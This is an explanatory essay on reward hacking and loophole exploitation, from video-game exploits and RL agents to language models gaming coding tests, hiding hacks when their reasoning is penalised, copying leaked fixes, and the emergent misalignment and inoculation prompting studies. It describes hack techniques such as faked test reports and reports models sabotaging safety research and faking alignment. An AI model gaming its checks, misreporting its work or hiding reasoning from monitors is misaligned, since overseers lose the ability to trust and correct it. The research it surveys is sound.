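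The imaginary game from the discussion of min-maxing shows why a patch to one cave may not be enough. Its quest pays 50 points a minute, and a cave whose enemy returns after t seconds pays 1,800/t. With a return time of 40 seconds the cave pays 45, so the quest is better. But suppose there is a second cave next door with the same timer. A player who alternates between them kills two enemies every 40 seconds and earns

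2 × 1,800/40 = 90 points a minute,

which is exactly what the original cave paid before the patch. With n caves close together, the return time has to exceed 36n seconds before the quest wins. That is 72 seconds for two caves and 180 for five.

Moving the caves apart doesn't reduce the player's score if the walk between them takes 20 seconds or less, because the player would otherwise spend that time waiting for the next enemy to appear. For a longer walk of w seconds, the player earns 60 points for each round trip of 2w seconds, or 1,800/w points a minute. The caves have to be more than 36 seconds apart to bring that below 50 points a minute.

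The designer could leave the caves alone and raise the quest's reward from 1,000 points to 1,900, or 95 a minute. Players would return to the quest, but they would also advance almost twice as fast, so the designer would then need to change anything balanced for slower players too.

### Agents that found another exploit

Researchers use small battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II* to test whether agents can cooperate, with a separate agent controlling each soldier or vehicle. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design these tests, told Dharna and colleagues how the agents exploited his team's reward function, which rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time. The agents let these shields recover and shot them down again instead of killing the Protoss units when they could.

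Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 100 of shields, and killing it outright earns a reward of 200. An agent that strips the shields four times earns 400 and can do it again, because the unit is still alive. After the researchers patched this exploit, the agents broke the simulator itself.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a longer series of surprises when they trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, blocks and ramps. The hiders got a head start. In early versions the playground had no boundaries, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, who couldn't catch them. The researchers then added boundaries and a penalty for going outside them.

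The agents then began to play something like the game the researchers had wanted. The hiders blocked the entrances to rooms, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers couldn't use it.

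Box surfing was probably possible from the start, but it would have been little use against hiders who never stopped to build a shelter. The patch made it useful. The ramp trick depended on a boundary, and the boundaries had been added as a patch. A patch can therefore give agents something new to exploit, as well as send them on to the next exploit.

Tournament organisers had a similar experience with Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for *Traveller*, a science-fiction game in which entrants spent an imaginary trillion credits on warships. Eurisko won in 1981 with many small, slow, heavily armed ships, while most entrants relied on a few large ones. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to favour more agile fleets, but Eurisko won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow down the others. The organisers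 then told Lenat they would stop holding the tournament if he won a third time, and he withdrew.

This story comes mainly from Lenat, who went through Eurisko's ideas, discarded the bad ones, and credited himself with about 60% of the victory. It is therefore better evidence of what a person and a program can find together than of how a program behaves when the rules change.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive experiments. That is sensible advice, but their cases come from a collection of surprises, which probably underrepresents patches that simply worked. Whidden's *Pokémon* agent, for example, stopped watching the water after a single change to its reward.

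### Bonuses that cancel out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how a designer can rule out one kind of exploit in advance in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). In one of their examples, taken from an earlier experiment, a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the bonus whenever the circle brought it closer to the goal.

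Their method gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the situation is. In a boat race, the potential could be the percentage of the course that the boat has covered. The bonus for going from s to the next situation, s′, is the change in potential. With no discounting (that is, with γ equal to 1), this is

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through situations s₀, s₁, … sₙ, the bonuses add up to

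[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the boat returns to where it began, sₙ is the same as s₀ and the total is zero. A boat that goes from 30% of the course to 33% and drifts back gains 3 points and loses 3, however many times it does so.

With discounting, the bonus becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the middle terms still cancel. The designer gives every ending a potential of zero, since otherwise a boat that ran out of time 90% of the way through the race would keep 90 points. The bonuses then change the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so whichever policy was best remains best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in some environments.

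The *StarCraft* reward lacked this property because it rewarded damage to shields but deducted nothing when they recovered. If the potential were minus the enemies' total health and shields, stripping 100 points of shields would add 100 to the reward, and letting them recover would subtract 100. The agents would then have no reason to wait for shields to recover.

But the same guarantee preserves the best policy even when the objective is bad. In CoastRunners, the main reward was points for hitting targets, so adding a bonus of this kind for progress along the course would leave circling as the best policy. Researchers would have to replace the points with a reward for finishing the race, and only then use potentials to help the agent learn. The method doesn't remove glitches either. A boat that slipped through a wall and came out near the finish would collect the full bonus for the distance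 it skipped. The method also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, and a badly chosen potential can keep an agent in a dead end for a long time.

### Answers left lying about

Language models learning to program are often rewarded when their code passes a set of tests. They can exploit even this seemingly sound reward by using other files on the computer. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of programming, command-line and office tasks. Some of the programming tasks required the model to write a missing feature for existing software, but models sometimes found a finished copy in a build folder or cache and used that instead. In other tasks, they searched the project's version history and retrieved a human programmer's fix.

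In one early run, models used leaked answers in 12.33% of all attempts at the feature-writing tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The two figures together show how well the leaks paid. Relative to an attempt without a leaked answer, an attempt with one was

(42.84 / 12.33) ÷ (57.16 / 87.67) ≈ 5.3

times as likely to earn something. More than two-fifths of the successes that training was reinforcing in these tasks involved copying.

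Zhang and colleagues repaired the environment by deleting the revealing history, the build files and the spare copies of the software, and by protecting the test files so that models couldn't alter the scoring. Changing the reward wouldn't have helped much, because the copied code did pass the tests. Their repair was much like Bungie closing every cave on Earth, except that Bungie had built the caves and knew where they were, while a team cleaning up other people's software can remove only the copies it finds.

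The office tasks took more tries to fix. The language model that graded them was too lenient about malformed commands. At step 93 of training, one attempt earned full marks although the software had rejected 90 of its commands. Two steps later, every attempt in the batch contained rejected commands, and the reward of the model being trained soon collapsed. The researchers went back to a saved copy of the model from step 70 and deducted 0.1 for each error, down to a minimum of zero. The problem returned by step 146. They went back to step 130, halved the permitted length of the model's responses and cut the number of turns from 150 to 50, but training collapsed again at step 187. They then restarted from step 170, ending any attempt at its first malformed command and giving it no reward. Training remained stable until step 270.

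An attempt that would otherwise have earned full marks lost everything after ten errors, so the deduction did nothing to discourage the next 80. Zhang and colleagues treat this problem separately from reward hacking, which seems right, since the malformed commands went unpunished but didn't raise the model's score. The researchers also had an advantage over game developers when making repairs. They could restore a copy of the model from before the trouble began, while Bungie couldn't erase its players' knowledge of the cave.

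### Training that hid the shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. One way to try to stop shortcuts is to penalise a model when it writes about taking one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

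Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent over the same period, so anyone who looked only at those words would have thought the model was hacking less.

Those percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's attempts, so the number of hidden hacks also depends on the total number of hacks. If the 26% rise reflects a rise in hacking itself, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. In that case, most of the change was in hidden hacks, which roughly quadrupled from about 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

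This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, and a solution's features are only indirect evidence of a hack. But in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. It is as if Bungie had punished the players it overheard discussing the cave without changing the six-second timer.

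Dharna and colleagues describe an older robotics experiment in which people watched video of a simulated claw and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to put the claw between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The experimenters responded by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This repair was better than penalizing written reasoning because it gave the judges more information, whereas such a penalty gives a model an incentive to supply less.

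### The "speedrun ruiner"

All these repairs began after somebody noticed a problem. A proposal nicknamed the "speedrun ruiner" would automate that step with a program that can tell when a player has broken a game instead of playing it well. Researchers would then use it on agents in training, where they want to make much the same distinction between an agent that has learned the task and one that has broken the simulation.

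A simple detector could find where a game stores the player's position, score and inventory, and look for sudden jumps in each. It would have to run fast enough not to slow the game down noticeably. Building one for a particular game seems feasible, but building one that works on any game is much harder, and an agent may learn to evade the detector. Google's result makes evasion a more serious worry if researchers turn the detector's warnings into a penalty.

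Sudden jumps in position are also an unreliable sign of an exploit. When speedrunners kill Link to move him across the map, his position changes abruptly, although the game is working as Nintendo designed it. The boat in CoastRunners never jumped, so a detector based on sudden jumps would have missed the exploit.

A more ambitious detector would learn from people's judgments of what counts as a glitch. Critics object that if human feedback can teach a machine such a fuzzy category, researchers could use the same feedback to train the agent directly, and if it can't, the detector won't work. This assumes that the two jobs are equally difficult, which they may not be. Someone who watches a burning boat go round in circles can see that something has gone wrong without being able to teach it to race. Supporters claim only that a detector could take fewer resources, since researchers could use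 one for many agents, and that it might catch problems other checks miss.

A glitch detector that worked too well could also flag good solutions, because some of them look strange. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, looked like a mistake to people who knew Go. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated walking robot whose trials normally ended as soon as its torso dropped too low. When Batra and colleagues removed that limit to see what else the robot could learn, it fell over immediately and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. A detector might well flag this behavior, and whether it should depends on whether the robot needs to walk.

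## Exploiting a task while knowing what was meant

The simulated robot that slid along on its hips could not know whether anyone wanted it to walk, whereas a speedrunner who takes Link through a closed door knows that Nintendo meant players to finish three dungeons first. A language model can know what was meant, not know, or be somewhere in between, so it helps to separate three cases.

An exploit is *unaware* if the agent doesn't know what the designer intended, as with the boat in CoastRunners and other agents trained from scratch. It is *unthinking* if the agent could state the intention when asked but doesn't consider it while acting. It is *deliberate* if the agent considers the intention and does something else.

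People go against what was meant through ignorance, through inattention and on purpose. Somebody new to video games might walk through a wall without realising it was supposed to be solid, and a driver who knows the speed limit may break it because she isn't paying attention. Most players who exploit a game do so deliberately, since it is hard to look for a way round the designer's plan without some idea of the plan. Johnson's *Civilization* players knew that they were breaking the game. There are exceptions, such as the *Pokémon* runners who used the text trick before anyone was sure whether it was a glitch.

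The remedy differs too. Clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that didn't know what the designer wanted, if it can read them, and a reminder may help one that knew but wasn't thinking about it. An agent that exploits a task deliberately already knows what the designer wanted, so telling it again may not help.

### Children who find loopholes

Psychologists have studied deliberate exploits in children, who are often given instructions they don't want to follow. *Loopholes*, by Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, describes a girl whose father tells her that it's time to put the tablet down. She puts it down on the table and keeps playing. Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers, had a similar experience with his own five-year-old, according to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*.

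*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), which draws on Bridgers's later research, lists four requirements for exploiting a loophole like this. The girl has to know what she wants, work out what her father wants, see that the two conflict, and notice that his words can mean something else. A child who thought her father wanted the tablet on the table would just be obeying him.

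Bridgers and colleagues asked 260 parents about loophole use by 425 children aged 3 to 18. One child, told to hold hands while crossing the road, held their own hand. 93% of the parents could pick out the loophole when given a definition and two short stories. They reported that 45% of the children currently used loopholes and that another 15% had done so in the past. On average, the habit began at 5.6 years, peaked at 7.4 and tapered off at 9.3.

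These figures depend on parents' memories and on their ability to tell a deliberate loophole from a misunderstanding. The youngest reported starting age was two, and a two-year-old who takes an instruction too literally may have misunderstood it.

Bridgers and colleagues suspected that children use loopholes because refusing outright gets them into more trouble. To test this, they gave 55 adults nine stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused, or found a loophole. On a four-point scale, the adults rated the expected trouble about 0.65 points lower for a loophole than for a refusal, and they thought the parent would find the loophole funnier. Twenty children aged four to ten also expected less trouble for a loophole. They smiled or laughed at 40% of the loopholes, 5% of the refusals and 5% of the obedient responses. The researchers called the study with children a pilot because it was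 so small.

The later *Learning Loopholes* combines four studies with 733 participants. Scientific American reports that one of them tested 108 children aged four to nine. The four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as ignoring the parent, while those aged five to eight expected less. In another, 140 children aged five to nine were asked to invent loopholes, and could do so reliably by the age of eight. *Learning Loopholes* also found that children expect other children to use loopholes more when goals conflict. Misunderstanding is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the behaviour, because children start using loopholes at about the age when they see an advantage in them, and expect them where there is a reason to use one.

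### When a loophole stops being funny

The discount has limits. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults stories about other adults. Half the participants read ordinary stories and half read stories with a moral violation. In an ordinary story, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces his basketball in the living room. In a story with a moral violation, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch. When a friend tells him to put it back, he does and takes another.

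People expected an ordinary loophole to bring less trouble than a refusal, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the moral stories, the difference was only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance, and people no longer found the loopholes funny.

Parece and colleagues asked another 150 adults to compare loopholes directly with refusal, to see whether a loophole might sometimes seem worse. Participants still judged refusal worse overall. The published statistics imply that they chose the loophole as the worse response about 15% of the time in ordinary stories and 32% in moral ones.

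People seem to apply the discount even when they know that the loophole was deliberate, and Parece and colleagues doubt that it depends on being able to claim a misunderstanding. In one of their examples, a teenager told to put some headphones on places them on their head and leaves the music blaring, and nobody would believe that this was an honest mistake. The discount disappears when somebody is wronged, much as the players Backus interviewed laughed at bugs but objected when people used them to beat others in tournaments.

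None of these participants was playing a video game, so the comparison with players is limited. A child who uses a loophole exploits the ambiguity of language to placate somebody, whereas a speedrunner who slips through a wall exploits a mistake in code and has nobody to placate. Still, the studies show that knowing what somebody meant and doing something else is an ordinary human ability, which most children acquire before they are ten.

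### Giving a language model something to want

Researchers have been reluctant to credit machines with the ability to exploit a task while knowing what was meant. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) argue in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that calling a program a cheat because it games its objective is like calling a collapsed bridge lazy. A person who uses a loophole has worked out the intended meaning and chosen another one, whereas the program only maximises what its designer specified, and the designer notices that this wasn't what they wanted.

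That describes the boat well. Murthy and colleagues tested whether it also described language models by giving several of them the stories they had used with children. Some of the models, including GPT-3, expected that using a loophole would get someone in less trouble than refusing, as children did. The models were much worse at inventing loopholes. Even the better ones only matched the youngest children, and mostly suggested hiding or pretending.

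*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* describes experiments in which researchers gave a model an ambiguous instruction and a goal that conflicted with the user's, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible. The stronger models often identified the ambiguity and chose the reading that suited the goal they had been given. The paper reports that the models that did this explicitly reasoned about both the ambiguity and the conflict.

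This is the clearest example of a language model deliberately exploiting an instruction, since it meets all four requirements. But the researchers created the conflict by telling the model which goal to pursue. Their result shows that a model can find a loophole when given a reason to, but not how often a model does so when someone simply asks it to write a program.

### What o3 said about its own conduct

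In tests that METR described in June 2025, o3 gamed about 30% of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks but fewer than 1% on a broader set of software tasks, though nobody had given it a competing goal. METR's best guess was that the rates differed because models could see the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its actions matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

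METR concluded that models like o3 game tasks for some reason other than a failure to understand what people want. The answers support this, since o3 evidently had the concept of a user's intention and could apply it to its own work, but they don't show that it had done so before it was asked.

Asking a model about intentions draws its attention to them and may also hint that something went wrong. Nobody asked o3 about them while it was working. A person who absent-mindedly eats a flatmate's yoghurt can immediately say, when asked, that the flatmate meant to eat it. o3's ten answers therefore make it unlikely that it didn't know what was intended, but they are as consistent with an unthinking exploit as with a deliberate one.

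### More thought, a warning and a way out

Some experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues help to separate those two possibilities. Reasoning training made gaming more common in their eight settings, which cover customer service, data entry, email, sales, two levels of programming and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They count an action as gaming if it scores well and developers or users didn't intend it, regardless of what the model knew.

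In the customer service case, the model is supposed to send everyone a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured whether it withheld the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones. If a model left it out for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be the difference, 20%. This is a sensible way to detect a bias, but no single omission counts as an exploit, and a model could produce the same pattern without thinking about its ratings.

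The evidence is more direct in the data-entry setting, where the description of one task was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty and worked out from the scoring program that an invented answer would pass, because the program checked only the format. It then made up a summary of the missing article.

More reasoning mostly didn't reduce gaming, which suggests that models weren't just gaming tasks by reflex. All six models with adjustable reasoning settings gamed more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models, however, had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, so some of their gaming may have been reflex.

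Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried telling models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. The rate of gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, where a model could reach its quota only by recording sales that didn't count, such as a colleague's, gaming fell almost to zero. It fell much less in the programming settings, where one test expected a wrong answer, so a model could pass every test only by writing a program that gave that answer.

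A model that stops exploiting a task when told to may not have considered the user's wishes before, or it may have guessed that nobody would mind. Exploits that continue after a warning are more informative, because the model has been told plainly what was intended. They look deliberate, though a model can also lose track of an instruction over several attempts at a difficult problem. The warnings were also unusually specific, and somebody using a model for real work wouldn't know which exploits to forbid.

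Some models seem to have gamed tasks because they had no acceptable way to fail. When the data-entry instructions told them to skip anything they couldn't do, the rate of gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well for programming. Most players exploit games for other reasons, and a speedrunner would still use a glitch if the game offered a way to give up.

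The models in this study, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, are mostly from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Gaming rates varied even within this generation. Grok 4 gamed the most on average, and the two Claude models gamed the least.

### Newer models on harder tasks

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks lasting 4 to 18 hours. The study counted an exploit attempt when a model's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering, for example by interfering with the scoring or trying to recover hidden answers. Language models read the record of every trial, and people checked each finding included in the count.

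Attempts occurred in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3% (11 of its 208 trials). Interfering with the scoring never raised a score, and only eight of the attempts earned anything.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that models have improved since o3. OWE-Bench was designed to be hard to exploit, and part of that work was telling agents to cheat and seeing what happened. The final scoring was also hidden from the models. If o3 gamed tasks mainly when it could read the scoring code, it might have behaved better here too.

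OWE-Bench also has unusual evidence about what models know. Cole and colleagues gave each model examples to work with, then scored its solution on hidden cases. On average, solutions scored 18 points higher on the examples than on the hidden cases. A suspicious reader might think the models knowingly built solutions that would pass the visible tests and fail everywhere else.

But when Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast their results, the models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. Argon, whose solutions fitted the examples most closely, overestimated its hidden scores by 40 points, more than any other model. If its forecasts were sincere, it mostly didn't realise how low those scores would be. That makes the gap look more like an engineer's overconfidence than a deliberate exploit, though the visible score was misleading either way.

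In a smaller audit, *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models from Chinese developers three attempts at each of 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs. People had already fixed these faults in later versions, but Gui had removed the fixes from the models' computers and cut off internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the fixes, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models tended to do this more on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately for comparison, did nothing that he considered cheating.

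Gui counts a model as cheating if it seeks information that dates from after the task's starting point or contains the answer. He excludes routine browsing of a project's history and anything the model remembers from training. These rules are reasonable for a benchmark, but the models may not have known them. He describes instructions to act as coding agents, reason step by step and use the available tools, but mentions no ban on looking for an existing fix. Outside a benchmark, an engineer repairing an old bug should check whether somebody has already fixed it.

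The two audits also measure different things. Cole and colleagues give the share of trials with an attempt. Gui chose tasks that were likely to provoke an attempt and lists which models made one on which tasks, so Gui's result doesn't contradict the 1.3%.

### A boat race without instructions

A model can also do badly because nobody has told it what to do. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) revived the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny grid worlds from 2017. Some of these worlds have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score, which measures how well it does what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high observed reward but does poorly on the hidden score.

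Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models without further training. The models received the grid, the symbol that represented them and a list of possible moves, but no explanation of the goal or the rewards. Çağatan and Zhao withheld this explanation partly so that the models wouldn't recognise a famous safety test and behave accordingly. This also means that a model that misses the goal may not know what the goal is.

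One environment has a dangerous shortcut and a supervisor who is sometimes absent. Taking the shortcut lowers the agent's observed reward only when the supervisor is present, but it lowers the hidden score every time. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, which fits the definition of reward hacking. Yet all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. An agent that understood the penalty and wanted to exploit it would have avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was there.

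Another world is a miniature version of CoastRunners, in which the agent gets a reward for stepping on arrows around a track. GPT-5-mini got stuck going back and forth between two squares and continued even after noting this. Çağatan and Zhao present this as an exploit, but it was a poor one.

| Model in the boat race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
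| Qwen3 Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3 Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |

Qwen3 Thinking completed proper laps and earned more of both rewards. GPT-5-mini's behaviour looked like that of the boat in the lagoon but, unlike the boat's circling, it didn't earn more than racing.

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether the model exploited the task because it didn't know what was meant. Telling Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score by 31 points, but it still scored well below Qwen3 Thinking, which wasn't given that instruction. The one-sentence instruction closed more than half of the 57-point gap between the two models, which suggests that missing instructions were the main problem, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that they weren't. The rest of the gap could be due to skill, since a model that knows it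 should go round a track may still be bad at steering.

Good behaviour can also be accidental. In a world designed to test whether an agent will let itself be switched off, Qwen3 Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the square that switches it off for an object to collect and walked onto it.

### Planning an exploit and weighing a wish

A model's written reasoning gives some indication of whether it exploited a task deliberately or without thinking. In tests described in a progress report, METR (2025) found that when a model had to reason to use a clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. A complicated exploit is therefore hard to carry out without leaving evidence in the reasoning, unless training has taught the model to leave things out, though a simple exploit may leave no evidence there.

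But a model can plan an exploit in detail without considering what anyone wants. In one of the runs that Gui reproduces, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash guessed that it was in a benchmark. It reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and revert it to an earlier date, so the real fix might still be somewhere on the computer. It searched several places, found nothing, and went back to working out its own fix. In the steps that Gui prints, it never considers whether whoever set the task would object.

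The model took a system apart to find out how it was built, much as a glitch hunter does. But a speedrunner can't plan to skip three dungeons without knowing that players are supposed to finish them, while a model looking for an existing fix needs to know only that the fix would pass the tests.

So a model that can say what the user wanted may not be exploiting tasks as players do, because it may not have had the user's intent in mind at the time. Some models probably did, particularly those that kept gaming a programming task after an explicit warning. The published evidence doesn't settle the question for o3's ten answers or for most of the runs in these audits.

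A more direct experiment would ask half of the models to state the user's intention before they begin, then compare how often each half games the task. If the models that were asked gamed it much less, the others probably committed many of their exploits without considering what the user meant. This wouldn't be conclusive, because being asked might also make a model suspect that somebody was checking.

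## Exploits that are permitted

A speedrunner who takes Link through a closed door can set a record in a category that permits the glitch, but moderators would reject the same run in a category that forbids it. Practising a forbidden glitch might also teach the player something that practising a permitted one does not. That would be hard to test on people, but researchers can train copies of a language model on the same exploit, permit it for only some of them, and compare how the copies behave afterwards.

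### Learning to cheat on code

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, with tests that a program could pass without solving the task. They first taught the model how to do this, either by describing the hacks in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that discussed them.

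The UK's AI Security Institute later copied the set-up, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes three of the hacks. A program could exit with the code for success before any test had run. It could return an object that counted as equal to anything, so it always matched the right answer. It could alter the test report to show failures as passes.

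Anthropic's model learned to hack, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. It sabotaged research on AI safety, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When researchers asked it "What are your goals?", half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

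MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with an extra line in the instructions, which began "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explained that hacking would help the researchers understand their training tasks. The model still hacked, but it committed sabotage and the other misconduct no more often than a model that had never learned to hack. A milder line, which said only that the task was unusual and that the model needed to make the grading script pass, worked equally well. Anthropic recommended the milder line because the first encouraged more hacking.

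Anthropic compared the result to Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and must lie to hide it. Lying during the game doesn't show that a player is a dishonest friend, because lying is part of the game. If he lied to his friends about money he owed, they would be right to think less of him.

### What a hack implies about the hacker

The Mafia comparison is about what other people can conclude from a lie, while the experiment is about what training does to the liar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a way to connect them. A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters from text, and later training settles what one of them, the Assistant, is like. On this theory, every training example is evidence about the Assistant. An Assistant that rigs a test without being asked is probably careless or dishonest, but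 one that rigs a test because the user asked for it is only following instructions.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious Assistant hacks an ordinary task half the time, and a decent one does so once in a hundred tasks. After a single hack, the chance that it is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%.

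Now suppose the instructions ask for the hack, and both kinds of Assistant comply 90% of the time. The chance is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 1%,

exactly what it was before. The hack is the same, but it no longer distinguishes one character from the other.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play. Marks and colleagues don't know how completely the theory explains what models do, and training doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

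### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking a model for bad behaviour during training to prevent it later. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues studied a simpler form in which the model learns by copying example answers instead of by trial and error.

The researchers start with requests and answers that teach a useful skill along with a bad habit. In one example, the request is for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, with a test that checks whether it returns 2 for 10. The answer is a function that always returns 2. The researchers keep this answer but add a sentence to the request, asking for code that works only on the test provided. They train the model on many such pairs, then give it ordinary requests without the added sentence.

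Wichers and colleagues think this works because a model that already hacks on request has little left to learn from the example. In the simplest case, where the model chooses between a hack and an honest answer, the push that one example gives towards the hack is proportional to

1 − p,

where p is the probability that the model would have hacked anyway. If p is 0.05 for an ordinary request and 0.95 for a request that asks for the hack, the added sentence cuts the push from 0.95 to 0.05.

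Their results mostly fit this explanation. Sentences that drew more bad behaviour from the untrained model tended to give better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. Irrelevant instructions, such as avoiding the programming language C#, gave much less protection. With two of the four sentences they tried, one small model trained entirely on hacked answers wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

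This explanation doesn't fully account for Anthropic's result, though. Wichers and colleagues set out to make a model hack less, and they succeeded. Anthropic's model hacked throughout its training but didn't develop the wider misconduct, a result the theory about character explains better.

Wichers and colleagues list several limits of the method. Trainers need to know about a bad habit in advance to ask for it. They also can't reliably predict which wording will work. When the habit was agreeing with a user's wrong answer, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" gave much better protection than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to. The group tested the method only on models trained to copy examples, not on reinforcement learning.

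### Mixed results in 2026

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both parts of Anthropic's finding with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by hacking. The model learned to hack with or without permission. Its misconduct increased when it didn't have permission, but when it did, it scored about the same for misconduct as models that had never learned to hack.

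They also tried giving the model a general belief that hacking was acceptable. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of hacking and defended this view in debate, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. General approval of hacking therefore did not have the same effect as permission given for the task at hand. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misconduct.

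The AI Security Institute's replication had less clear results. Golechha and colleagues found that several open models learned to hack consistently but misbehaved more widely only in some runs and on some tests. When they compared six versions of the instructions, misconduct on two of their tests was highest with lines meant to inoculate the model. They ran each version only once, on a fairly small model, so this is weak evidence that permission does harm, but it doesn't show a benefit.

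The theory about character also predicts that a hack somebody has expressly forbidden suggests worse character than one that was merely unrequested. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, tested this on models that had learned to hack without developing any wider misconduct. Partway through training, they added instructions describing hacking as terrible and evil. The models briefly hacked less, then went back to it, but their other behaviour hardly changed. The prohibition never appeared in their written reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it. Even so, the result counts against the idea that breaking a rule in training always teaches a model that it is a rule-breaker.

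In other studies, how well inoculation worked depended on what the trainers wanted. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three small models. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculation rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim, which takes more than no longer agreeing with it.

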